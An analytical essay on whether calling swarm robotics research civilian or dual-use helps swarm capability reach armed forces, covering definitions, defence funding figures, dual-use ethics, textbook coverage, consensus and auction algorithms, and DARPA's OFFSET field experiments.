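# Dual-use framing of civilian swarm robotics research and the spread of military AI

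## What a robot swarm is and who pays for the research

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by exchanging information with each other, with no single controller directing each machine. The robots may fly, drive or swim. Researchers usually introduce the subject through its civilian uses. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including search and rescue, precision agriculture, environmental monitoring and logistics. Armed forces want the same ability, and defence agencies pay for a good part of the research. Swarms are already used in war on a small scale. The question here is whether presenting the research as civilian helps the ability reach armed forces and spread between countries. Answering it requires a careful account of what counts as a swarm and who paid to develop it.

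### Three rules for a flock

One root of the field lies in computer animation. In 1986 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, wrote a program that simulated a flock of birds with no leader and no plan of the flock's path. Each simulated bird, or "boid", looks only at its near neighbours and follows rules that Lawlor, in *Boids*, a set of university lecture notes, states as follows:

- Separation: steer away from a neighbour that is too close.
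- Alignment: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the average position of your neighbours.

Each rule is a piece of vector arithmetic. Take a robot at position x with velocity v, whose neighbours have average position X and average velocity V. Then, at every time step,

change in velocity = a · (sum of x − xⱼ over every neighbour j that is too close) + b · (V − v) + c · (X − x)

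where a, b and c are weights that the programmer chooses. If c is too large the flock bunches up, and if it is too small the flock drifts apart. Nothing in the sum refers to the flock as a whole. The flock still turns together, because one boid's change of heading alters its neighbours' averages, and their response alters the averages of boids further off. Researchers call such group behaviour emergent. A programmer can add further terms, such as a pull towards a destination or a push away from a wall.

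A simulated boid gets its neighbours' positions directly from the program, but a real robot has to see its neighbours or hear from them by radio, which is why communication belongs in the definition of a swarm. *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a distributed algorithm of which each robot runs its own copy. It sets no minimum number of robots, so a swarm could have two or thousands. The brief also allows designs in which every message passes through one central robot. Winfield and colleagues are stricter on this point, because they use decentralised control to distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems.

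The stricter reading has a practical basis, because a group with no leader or fixed roles can keep working after it loses members. Winfield and colleagues say this robustness comes automatically. That seems too strong, since a group that survives the loss of a tenth of its members may still fail if its radio link fails. UNIDIR called the technology "rather brittle" outside laboratories and controlled airspace.

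People still command swarms. An operator may give the group a goal, or pick a behaviour from a library stored on each robot, and let the robots divide the tasks among themselves. UNIDIR argues that steering each robot by hand becomes counterproductive, and most likely impossible, as the swarm grows.

### Crowds of drones that are not swarms

Journalists call almost any large number of drones a swarm. On 3 February 2026 the Chinese company EHang used a single computer to fly 22,580 drones at once over a park in Hefei, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, called the formation a swarm. In an earlier record display of 15,947 drones at Liuyang, each drone followed a programmed flight path, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that the 1,218 drones Intel choreographed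 for the 2018 Winter Olympics flew a set pattern and did not interact. If one drone drops out of a light show, it leaves a hole in the picture, whereas the remaining members of a capable swarm divide the missing drone's work among themselves.

Military cases are harder to classify because, from the ground, a well-planned attack can look as if the drones are coordinating with one another. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, attributes the success to eighteen months of preparation and reports no collective behaviour among the drones. It also classifies Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones as large salvos. The drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute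 targets among themselves after losses.

Verbruggen gives "the 2019 drone attacks by Yemenite rebels" as a borderline case. She thinks it likely that one application sent commands to several drones at once and that the drones did not communicate with each other. She does not name the site. The best-known attack of that year struck the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais on 14 September and disrupted half of the country's oil production, according to the Saudi account in CSIS's *Houthis Strike Saudi Oil Infrastructure*. Yemen's Houthi rebels said they used ten drones. The Washington Institute gives a reported figure of eighteen, and cruise missiles may also have been used. A UN panel of experts, whose findings USIP's *U.N. Report* reproduces, judged the Houthis unlikely to be responsible because the weapons could not have reached the targets from Houthi territory.

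If this is the attack Verbruggen meant, she probably named the wrong attacker. That mistake would not affect her technical point about the drones, but the evidence supports nothing stronger than "likely". Several weapons arriving together would look much the same whether they had exchanged messages in flight or followed a preset schedule.

Haider and Schmidt (2022), two officers at a NATO-affiliated air power centre, drew a different conclusion from that difficulty. Their paper, *Defining the Swarm*, observed that a commander, a developer and a defender each need something different from a definition. A defender facing forty incoming drones cares little how they coordinate. The paper therefore proposed defining a swarm by its outward appearance, as a formation of several machines that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective, and leaving the inner workings to sub-categories. A Shahed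 salvo could meet that definition. The developer's definition is better for tracing how research reaches weapons, though, because swarm laboratories contribute coordination software, and a salvo on fixed routes depends little on it.

Verbruggen wrote in 2021 that swarms in that narrower sense did not yet exist on the battlefield, but this is no longer true. A Ukrainian operator using Styx, a system from the company Swarmer, sets the mission and the target area, and the drones can divide reconnaissance and strike roles, react to losses and adjust their routes. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake develop such systems and want NATO to adopt them, and it is unclear from the figure how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with each other. Militarnyi describes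 groups of three, eight or even twenty-five drones as technologically significant but tactical, and finds that neither side has yet combined coordination with large numbers of drones.

Civilian use has been slower. In a paper accepted for publication in November 2024, Winfield and colleagues wrote that they knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm, only demonstrations, mostly within research projects.

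### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The flocking rules require only a few averages and a sum, which a very cheap processor can compute. They need no artificial intelligence, in the sense of software that has learned from data. Drones can also divide tasks using ordinary arithmetic. Each drone scores itself on distance, payload and remaining battery, and the one with the best score takes the job.

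Learning matters most in perception. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, describes a 2026 demonstration on a Maryland farm in which the company Auterion sent five small quadcopters against a Cold War tank. The operator marked five patches of the tank on the image from the lead drone's camera and pressed one button. Each drone then flew the last 200 metres on its own, locked on to its patch, and would have followed if the tank had moved. The drones carried chalk instead of explosives. Computer vision did the difficult work, but a human had divided up the aim points, so that stage involved little swarming.

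Planning is a second entry point. *CommandSwarm* (2026) uses compact language models to turn a command in ordinary language into a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that robots can execute, and a parser checks the result. The third is tactics. Developers can write the rules by hand, or they can let a program play thousands of simulated engagements and keep what works. Verbruggen describes a December 2020 test of hand-written tactics in the US military's Golden Horde programme, in which two weapons chose from a pre-programmed playbook and still bombed the wrong target.

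A laboratory can therefore advance swarming without advancing military AI in any strong sense, and vice versa, but a weapon that finds its own targets as part of a group needs both.

### Who pays, and for what

Civil science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), fund research chiefly for its scientific merit and public benefit. Defence research agencies fund work that could meet a military need, even a distant one. The best known is the US agency DARPA, whose OFFSET programme developed swarms for urban combat. Companies fund research that they hope will lead to products they can sell. Border and police forces, which together with defence and intelligence bodies make up the security agencies, also have an interest in the research. UNIDIR, for instance, lists the European Union initiative Roborder among projects for autonomous border surveillance.

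The United States publishes the most convenient figures on research funding. Its universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026) from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. The federal government supplied 55% of this and business about 5%. Medical research dominates the total, and the Defense Department's $10.2 billion is small by comparison. The proportions are quite different in the fields that swarm robotics researchers come from, according to the breakdown in NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

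| Field, fiscal year 2024 | All federal money at universities | Defense Department | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | $1,580 million | $1,064 million (67%) | $45 million (3%) |
| Electrical engineering | $3,231 million | $1,939 million (60%) | $572 million (18%) |
| Mechanical engineering | $1,754 million | $874 million (50%) | $290 million (17%) |
| Computer and information sciences | $2,597 million | $1,151 million (44%) | $910 million (35%) |

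The table has no separate line for robotics or swarms. Its totals also include the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which works mainly for government and accounts for $2.55 billion of research spending, so an ordinary engineering department probably depends on defence money less than the table suggests. Still, the NSF funded slightly more university research than the Defense Department in 2014, and about 30% less than the department by 2024.

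The purpose of the funding matters as much as its source. Basic research seeks knowledge with no particular use in view, such as a proof that a group following certain local rules will never break apart. Applied research has a practical aim, such as finding out whether those rules still work inside a building where radio is poor. Experimental development, which includes building prototypes, uses that knowledge to make a new or better product.

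The Pentagon numbers these steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists 6.1 for basic research, 6.2 for applied research, 6.3 for advanced technology development and 6.4 for advanced components and prototypes, with further codes for full systems. Codes 6.1 to 6.3 form the "science and technology" budget, which was $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the department's main research and development account. The phrase "science and technology" can mislead because NCSES's *Department of Defense research, development, test, and evaluation categorization* counts code 6.3 as experimental development. A university with a defence "science and technology" grant may therefore be doing anything from pure mathematics to building demonstrators.

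The Defense Department provides a larger share of federal funding for university research when the work is closer to a product. NCSES's *Federal obligations for applied research performed at higher education institutions* shows that the department provided 7% of the $18.5 billion that federal agencies committed to applied research at universities in fiscal 2024. For experimental development, it provided 71%, or $2.77 billion of $3.90 billion, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for experimental development performed at higher education institutions*. Nearly a third of that $2.77 billion was for medical work. In computer science, which includes little medical work, the department provided 36% of applied research funding and almost 99% of development funding, and the NSF reported no development funding. An American academic who has worked out a swarm algorithm on a civil grant and wants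 federal money to develop it further on campus will find most of that money at the Defense Department.

### How a capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to more states, armed groups or units. The familiar form is a shipment of goods, such as a container of drones. A capability can also spread as software, when somebody copies a code repository, or as know-how, when an engineer explains which settings kept the robots from colliding. It can also spread when a researcher changes employer or goes home after a doctorate.

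These intangible forms matter a great deal for swarms. Verbruggen expected the control software to be costly and the individual drones to be cheap, and UNIDIR notes that small robotic platforms are available worldwide. A state or armed group that can already buy the aircraft mainly lacks the means to make them work together, which can be transferred without shipping any goods.

Two international arrangements affect such transfers. One is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law.

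The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that restrict exports of missiles and drones above set limits on how far a single craft can fly and how heavy a load it can carry.

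## What "dual use" means and how the label could spread weapons

In its plainest sense, "dual use" means having both civilian and military uses, as in the Wassenaar lists. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. A motor, a radio or a piece of flight software can be dual use in this sense without being sinister, and an export officer can apply the term without deciding whether any of the uses is good.

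In research ethics, calling a technology "dual use" also involves judging its uses as good or bad. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, describes the general idea as a technology with a good intended use and a bad second use that its developers did not intend. One of his examples is a technique for turning bacteria into an aerosol of particles a few microns across, which is used with one species to control gypsy moths but could spread anthrax if used with a very similar species.

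Forge thinks the possibility of misuse is far too loose a test, because almost anything would pass it. He defines an item as dual use if weapons were not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that somebody will build it into an improvised one. Risk and threat depend on who is present and what they can do, so whether an item is dual use can change with time and place. For example, he says scissors are dual use from the airport security screen until the passenger leaves the baggage hall.

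A third sense comes from *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of human operators working with drone swarms in disasters. It was written within STEADFAST, a Dutch project whose full title names both military and first-responder operations. Longo argues that dual use also concerns the "movement of capabilities" and categories between settings. Algorithms, datasets, engineers' expertise, ways of buying equipment and ideas such as "vulnerable person" can all move. A system that picks out vulnerable people after an earthquake might later pick out "suspicious" ones, with little change to the aircraft. *The limits of dual use*, an article about neuroscience, goes further and calls the term misleading because the boundary between civilian and military work has blurred. It proposes that regulators look instead for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and war.

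### Three test cases

In Longo's hypothetical example, a rescue service buys a swarm to map floods and a border agency later flies it. The civilian-military sense of dual use barely covers this change. *Domesticating the Drone* (Boucher, 2014), a study of European drone policy, counts border patrol as a civil use of drones, along with forest management and fire services, so by that classification both uses of the swarm are civil. Forge's definition doesn't cover the change either, since a surveillance drone is not a weapon. Righetti and Boulanin use a looser ethical definition that includes any potentially harmful second use the developers did not intend, but it applies here only if one regards the surveillance as harmful. Longo's sense covers the case without that judgement. It also suggests checking whether the software that used to mark stranded people now marks people crossing the border.

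Drones in light shows such as EHang's typically follow preset paths, so there is little swarm software to pass on, though the aircraft and radio links could still have military uses. Under Forge's definition, whether the drones are dual use depends on where they are. A small aircraft that is harmless in one town is a plausible bomb carrier in a region where an armed group already builds bomb-carrying drones. The organisers also know how to charge, launch and keep apart thousands of aircraft. An armed force might well want that logistical experience, but it would not teach anyone how to make drones divide up a task.

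A defence agency might pay for a swarm to find people inside buildings, and the research team might then add an earthquake scenario to its paper. The swarm has both uses, so "dual use" is accurate in the export-control sense, but in the research-ethics sense it gets the order wrong, because the military purpose came first. Forge calls a bad first purpose with a good second one "a kind of reverse dual use" and leaves it out of his definition. A reader who has the ethical sense in mind will wrongly think the military use was accidental, even though nobody has lied.

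### The property and the label

A swarm can have a military use whether or not anybody calls it dual use. Forge writes that if research leads to a dual-use technology, it was dual-use research "regardless of whether anyone was aware of this". For example, Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use Betaflight, an open-source program for controlling multi-rotor drones, in kamikaze drones, Righetti and Boulanin report. The manufacturers could have done so whatever Betaflight's developers had called it.

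Dual-use framing means labelling research as civilian, or as equally civilian and military, in proposals, papers, contracts and publicity. This label is distinct from the property of dual use, which is that a technology can serve both purposes. Anyone who blames the framing for the spread of weapons has to show that the label added to the effect of the property. If weapon makers would have copied the code anyway because it works and is free, the label doesn't explain the spread.

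This separation is imperfect. Forge's definition of the property includes intention, and outsiders learn about intentions mainly from what researchers write. A proposal that names rescue as its main purpose therefore appears to meet that part of the definition, whatever the real reason for the work. Forge also makes a value judgement, classing all weapons innovation as bad, even in the national defence of friendly states. He says that he assumes this without arguing for it in the article. Righetti and Boulanin say that military use is not necessarily misuse, and Ukraine's engineers would presumably agree. One can trace how a capability spreads without first deciding whether its spread is bad.

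Labels leave a written record, which makes them measurable up to a point. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, examined 17,952 Estonian research-funding records from 2000 to 2019. They turned the title and abstract of each project into a vector g of word weights, in which rarer words count for more. For each theme, such as dual-use technology or explicit talk of war, they averaged the vectors of published abstracts on that theme (p) and of comparison abstracts matched by field and year (n). With g scaled to length one, a project's score is

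score = g · (p − n) / ‖p − n‖

so a high score means wording close to the theme. After 2014, when war began in the Donbas region of Ukraine, the share of projects with strongly dual-use wording grew faster than before, by an extra 0.6 of a percentage point a year. The average score for explicit war language did not rise and may have fallen slightly. The contrast is weaker once each project counts in proportion to its money, because war language then shows a small increase too, though a statistically doubtful one.

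These are yearly averages from one country, and Gao and Ding present the result as an association, without claiming that the war caused it. They also interpret it as a real change in capabilities rather than relabelling, but their method cannot support that interpretation because it uses only titles and abstracts. A team that changed only its vocabulary could get the same score as one that changed its work. Distinguishing between them would require looking at what each team built.

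### Four things the label might do

When research is described as civilian, a civil agency may pay for work that armed forces also want, and researchers who would refuse a weapons contract may accept defence money because the work sounds broader. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines calls for proposals in a collection of 7,187 US Defense Department documents from 2007 to 2023. A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" basic research but requires a connection to long-term national security needs. Its aims include developing new capabilities for the department and training students for the defence workforce. "Basic" is a different label from "civilian", but either can make researchers feel less connected to weapons.

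Boucher describes a 2009 hearing at which 49 experts discussed light unmanned aircraft for the European Commission. According to the hearing's report, the military market alone was "insufficient to effectively amortise" development costs, but sales of civil drones could help to offset them.

The label may also make it easier to recruit researchers. Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them think about the work without considering its end use. As an example, they cite a debate in Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school about the ethics of defence money, in which Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, was treated as non-weapons research because the university had not built any weapons onto it. But calls for proposals and policy debates cannot show how many people would have stayed away if the wording had been blunter.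 Finding that out would require interviews with people who applied and people who did not.

*A Drone by Any Other Name* (PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the name used for unmanned aircraft, among other details, affects public support for them. In the experiment, 877 American online workers read a short scenario about a government or company looking into uses for the aircraft. The experiment randomly varied the name ("drone", "aerial robot", "unmanned aerial vehicle" or "unmanned aerial system"), the purpose and several other details. The name made no detectable difference to support. The purpose made the largest difference of the details varied, with support highest for environmental work such as water sampling and lowest for security work such as looking for illegal activity. Support was even more closely associated with how much people trusted the aircraft's user,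 but the experiment only measured trust and did not vary it.

Publicists therefore probably gain something by talking about floods instead of policing, but nothing by avoiding the word "drone". European planners had a similar idea. Boucher found that participants in the Commission's consultations welcomed the benefits of civil drones for military ones, yet the 2013 roadmap that followed proposed playing down the military connection and emphasizing uses such as search and rescue. He thought this might increase resistance instead. The American experiment did not test that possibility, because none of its participants read about a rescue drone and then learned that it also had a military use.

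Longo adds that words such as "life-saving" can put a "moral halo" around a swarm, which makes criticizing the technology seem like criticizing rescue. He also distinguishes acceptance from legitimacy. People may tolerate a swarm because they have heard only about its rescue work, but that does not mean anyone has justified its other uses to them.

The other two effects depend less on persuasion. Export rules largely exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish without restriction, so the wording of a contract can change the legal status of research. A civilian purpose also gives researchers a respectable reason to publish everything.

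However, roboticists may not often need that reason. Righetti and Boulanin point out that the biology preprint server bioRxiv screens submissions for dangerous material, whereas robotics has no such screening and gives authors no incentive to assess risks before they post code. A civilian label adds little where researchers already share their work openly, but it should matter more where someone such as a cautious sponsor or a university committee might otherwise object.

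### The label as a warning

There is a good case that calling research dual use makes it safer. Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to use the term more, in the ethical sense, as the start of a risk assessment. Some work deserves more attention because it is easier to misuse. Swarming offers malicious actors more opportunities than surgical robotics does, and a mature software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. A team can rate the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 each and multiply the two ratings. The team may not need to act on a score of 1, but a 9 requires drastic action, which could mean not publishing. For scores in between, it could release its code in stages, restrict access to people it has checked, or leave out a function. Righetti and Boulanin think indiscriminate secrecy would be very damaging. Their roadmap also includes teaching and agreed red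 lines.

Longo's safeguards start earlier, in the design. Developers would limit the purposes for which a system may use its data and keep those uses traceable. He also asks them whether the same data fusion is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces" and, if so, how they keep the two categories separate. A team that describes its swarm as purely civilian is unlikely to ask this. The manifesto *Quantum scientists for disarmament* (2026) proposes a public database of every military-funded project at public universities, including those that aim at dual-use technology, so that the label would be useful to outsiders as well.

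Export law also gives this view some support, because putting an item on a dual-use list makes it harder to export. The labels "civilian" and "dual use" can therefore have opposite effects, since "dual use" discloses the military use that "civilian" leaves out.

But disclosure helps only if someone has to act on it. Some funders require an impact assessment, so applicants who call their research "dual use" may have to do real work. Righetti and Boulanin, however, find no regulation specific to robotics and little guidance, so in many cases a researcher can use the term to interest both civilian and military sponsors without assessing anything. The warning is now mostly voluntary, which is a reason to strengthen it rather than drop the term.

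### The argument in six premises

The claim that dual-use framing helps swarm capability to reach armed forces and spread between countries can be set out as follows:

1. Civilian and military swarms share core methods.
2. Security agencies fund much of the university work.
3. The stated civilian purpose often differs from what developers build or what customers buy.
4. Results, code and people from this research reach armed forces.
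5. Export rules let much of this through, partly because of the label.
6. Without the label, less would have spread.

Military capability could spread even if premises 2 and 3 were false, because an army can copy a swarm algorithm that a civil agency funded and a sincere rescue researcher published. Those two premises matter mainly for whether the label misleads people and who is responsible if it does. Premises 1, 4 and 5 describe how laboratory research could end up in weapons, and only premise 6 is the claim that the label increases this spread.

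**Shared methods.** Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, describes military interest and academic swarm robotics as developing together, with common principles such as local sensing and no central control. These principles are weak evidence that civilian and military swarms share methods, since computer animators use some of them too. The premise of shared methods would be false if engineers had to rewrite the coordination software to turn a rescue swarm into an attack swarm, rather than just change the sensors, the payload and the objects that the drones look for.

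**Security funding.** A grant-by-grant count could refute this premise if it showed that security agencies pay for only a small part of university swarm research. University-wide totals are too broad to settle the question. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, but that is weak evidence of how its swarm laboratories are funded. The database proposed in the quantum scientists' manifesto would help with the count, although public records tend to understate the military share because they leave out classified work.

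Comparing proposals with prototypes and purchase orders would show whether projects served their stated purpose. If most projects that promised disaster response delivered equipment for it, and fire brigades or relief agencies bought that equipment, the premise would be false. Poor sales alone would not confirm the premise, since the developers of a rescue swarm that nobody bought may have honestly meant it for rescue.

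One traced case is enough to show that civilian swarm research transfers to military developers. Refuting the claim that this transfer matters would require showing that those developers wrote their own coordination software, hired few people from university swarm laboratories and made little use of published results. A citation in a weapon maker's paper is only modest evidence of transfer, because authors often cite work they don't use.

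**Export rules.** This premise has two parts, and the second is easier to refute. Frequent licence refusals for swarm software and know-how would count against the first part. The second would be false if officials decided cases on technical performance or on whether the results were public, and the researchers' stated purpose made no difference.

We can't directly observe how military swarm capability would have spread without the dual-use label, so the evidence has to come from comparing similar projects with different descriptions, or countries that present swarm research as military with countries that present it as civilian. If capability spread about as fast in both groups, that would seriously weaken the claim that the label helps spread weapons. Some of the history already casts doubt on that claim. According to Hälterlein, the US Air Force announced plans in 1998 for a swarm of small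 loitering munitions (weapons that circle before they attack), and by 2021 at least eleven states had announced military swarm programmes. Those governments did not need a civilian label to begin, although civilian research may still have saved them time and money.

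## What carries over from search and rescue to attack

Whether civilian and military swarms share core methods is a technical question, which can be checked by looking in each method for steps that engineers would have to rewrite for an attack. The three standard methods are simple enough to check by hand. Coverage spreads robots over an area, consensus gives them a common estimate of some quantity, and an auction divides jobs among them.

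### Covering an area

Suppose several drones have to keep watch over a flooded district. Cortés, Martínez and colleagues (2002), in *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks*, set out a method that needs no leader. Each drone repeats three steps:

1. Find the region of points that are nearer to it than to any other drone.
2. Calculate the centre of that region, counting important points more heavily.
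3. Fly towards the centre.

In symbols, drone i at position pᵢ has the region Vᵢ, the centre Cᵢ and the velocity uᵢ:

Vᵢ = all points q for which ‖q − pᵢ‖ ≤ ‖q − pⱼ‖ for every other drone j

Cᵢ = ∫ q φ(q) dq / ∫ φ(q) dq, with both integrals over Vᵢ

uᵢ = g · (Cᵢ − pᵢ)

Here g sets how fast the drone responds, and φ(q) is the importance of point q. A drone can find its region using only the positions of the drones whose regions border its own.

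For example, two drones might cover a straight 10-kilometre road where every point matters equally. They start at kilometres 1 and 3, so the boundary between their regions is at kilometre 2. One region runs from 0 to 2, with its centre at 1, and the other runs from 2 to 10, with its centre at 6. When the drones move to those centres, the boundary shifts to 3.5 and the new centres are at 1.75 and 6.75. Further rounds bring the drones closer to 2.5 and 7.5, the midpoints of the two halves of the road.

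The drones settle because every move, and every redrawing of the boundaries, lowers the sum over the district of the squared distance from each point to its nearest drone, weighted by the point's importance. They may still settle into a poor arrangement. For example, if the district has two trouble spots, too many drones can end up at one of them. If a drone crashes, its neighbours' regions grow into the gap at the next calculation.

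Only φ depends on the purpose. Cortés and colleagues describe it as a measure of information or of the probability "that some event take place". The event could be a person waiting on a roof or a vehicle crossing a border. They list both surveillance and search and recovery as future uses, and their funders included the NSF, the Army Research Office and DARPA.

### Agreeing on an estimate

Drones over the same flood may get different readings. Suppose that three of them put the depth of water at a bridge at 10, 20 and 60 centimetres. Drone 2 can exchange messages with drones 1 and 3, which are too far apart to reach each other. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a rule by which each drone repeatedly moves its estimate x towards those of its neighbours:

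xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε · (sum of xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t) over every neighbour j)

Here t is the round number. The step ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, so in this case it must be below ½. With ε = ¼, the estimates are 12.5, 27.5 and 50 after one round, and about 16.3, 29.4 and 44.4 after two. They approach 30, the average of the three original readings. The average of the estimates stays the same in every round because when one drone adds an amount to its estimate on account of a neighbour, the neighbour subtracts the same amount from its own.

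The alignment rule for flocking is the same calculation with velocities instead of depths. If each pair of neighbours also has a fixed offset to keep, the drones settle into a formation. Neither version depends on why the drones are flying.

Consensus has weaknesses that matter more in war. If the radio network splits in two, the halves generally cannot agree. If drone 3 never changes its estimate, the other two will drift to its value of 60. In a rescue the likely cause is a faulty sensor, but an opponent who took over one drone could cause the same drift. Olfati-Saber and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries complicate the analysis, and they limit their paper to agents that cooperate. The Army Research Office supported that work too, and co-author Fax was an engineer at the defence company Northrop Grumman.

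### Auctioning the jobs

In an auction, somebody announces the jobs, each robot bids on them, and the lowest bid wins. Here, each bid is the robot's travel time in minutes.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Robot 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Robot 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The lowest bid in the table is robot 1's 2 minutes for site A, so robot 1 gets A and leaves the bidding. The lowest remaining bid for B or C is robot 2's 4 minutes for B, so robot 2 gets B. Robot 3 gets C, which takes it 5 minutes to reach. Total travel time is 11 minutes, and every other one-to-one assignment takes at least 13.

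Suppose robot 1 breaks down before it leaves. Site A has no robot, so the auctioneer announces it again. Robot 2 bids 3 minutes and robot 3 bids 6, so robot 2 wins A in addition to B. The winning bids now add up to 12, but this isn't the real travel time, because robot 2 can't travel to both sites from its starting point. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) deals with this by letting a robot bid from a site it has already won. If A is 2 minutes from B, robot 2 bids 2 for A and can reach both sites within 6 minutes.

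Taking the lowest bid each time is quick but not always best. For example, robot 1 might bid 1 for site A and 2 for site B, while robot 2 bids 2 for A and 10 for B. The auction would send robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B, for a total of 11, although the opposite assignment would total 4.

*Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024) describes MURDOCH, an auction system in which any robot or human can put a task up for auction, so the auctioneer need not be a central computer. Robots can also do without an auctioneer and settle who has won by consensus. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-robot Task Allocation for Multi-object Transportation with Infeasible Tasks* (2024) traces that design to a 2009 algorithm by Choi and colleagues. Bids can include more than distance. In *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch*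 (2020), a bid is a weighted sum of quantities such as travel distance and task priority.

Sites A, B and C could be collapsed houses, ambulance calls or enemy positions, and the table and the result would be the same. The premise of shared methods therefore holds in theory for all three techniques. But the theory leaves out most of what a working swarm needs, and rescue and attack might differ in those parts.

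### How much else a military swarm needed

RISE is a swarm system that Northrop Grumman built for DARPA's OFFSET programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports the system's last OFFSET field experiment, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. One operator ran 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, out of 274 the team had brought. The operator sketched commands on a map, software turned the sketches into jobs, and the vehicles bid for the jobs. Each bid reflected the vehicle's distance from the job, battery level and mechanical health. Bids to dispatch ambulances might use the same factors.

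The auction was a small part of the work. The team began with ordinary Wi-Fi, but concrete buildings blocked the signal in large areas, so they switched to mesh radios, which relay messages from vehicle to vehicle. The standard messaging software clogged the network once there were more than a few tens of vehicles, so they wrote their own. Each vehicle also needed path planning, obstacle avoidance, current software and a calibrated flight controller. The single operator had the help of a commander, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff. The work took about four years and included experiments at five military ranges.

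Most of that labour came from the size of the swarm and the concrete in the town, so a fire service with 174 robots in a ruined city would have needed it too. Rescue robots already use some of the same technology. *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020) covers mesh networks and the Robot Operating System, widely used robot software that RISE also runs on.

RISE's engineers introduced a new messaging system because of the number of vehicles, but they did not rewrite any software to prepare for an attack. At one experiment another company, Heron Systems, replaced the central bidding with decentralised auctions, and the rest of RISE still worked with them. Tactics were even easier to change. When the field crew wanted drones with low batteries to land near a recovery point, the team altered the landing tactic, checked it in simulation within two hours and used it the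 same day on more than seventy drones. Northrop's engineers have an interest in making integration look easy, but their detailed account of what went wrong makes the rest more believable.

### What does not carry over

**Jammed communications.** RISE's radio troubles came from walls and its own traffic, whereas a jammer adds interference that an opponent can aim and adjust. Rescue research does help with loss of signal, since robots in mines and collapsed buildings often lose contact. One approach is to reduce the robots' need for messages. *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026) has each robot estimate where the others are and run the whole auction by itself. All the robots apply the same rule, so they reach the same result if their estimates are close enough. Each robot settles its task only once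 every 20 time steps, by a majority vote of its recent results, to avoid constant switching. Two robots could still choose the same job if their estimates differ too much.

Only RISE's ground vehicles could work without satellite positioning, using a laser scanner and sensors that count wheel turns. Even these could not fix their positions accurately enough to enter buildings reliably. The Fort Campbell mission had four phases: deployment, reconnaissance, an urban raid and the seizure of key terrain. Taranta and colleagues took part mainly in the reconnaissance, which worked best and was the phase most like a disaster survey. An army could borrow indoor navigation methods from rescue robotics, where this is also a hard problem, but not a defence against an opponent who broadcasts false satellite signals.

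**Recognising military targets.** The organisers at Fort Campbell put up 1,901 printed tags to stand for people and objects, including hostile fighters, medics and bombs. A large outer pattern showed what a robot had found, such as a person, and a smaller inner pattern showed whether that person was hostile, friendly or harmless. In one run, a swarm of 100 robots found about 600 of these tags in 20 minutes. This is good evidence that the swarm could cover the area, but almost none that it could recognise targets, because real fighters do not wear labels and may dress as civilians. Rescue software can help find people, which is the easier half of the problem, but rescue work does not require it to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

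**Weapons safety.** RISE's vehicles carried Bluetooth transmitters in place of weapons. The operator could use a separate radio channel to order every drone to land and shut down its motors. This is a sensible precaution for unarmed drones, but an armed drone that lands in a street is still dangerous. Weapons also make small errors more serious. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (Cheraghi, Shahzad and Graffi, 2021) lists as one drawback of decentralisation that a robot may act differently from the rest. In a flood survey that robot wastes its battery, but an armed one could injure someone.

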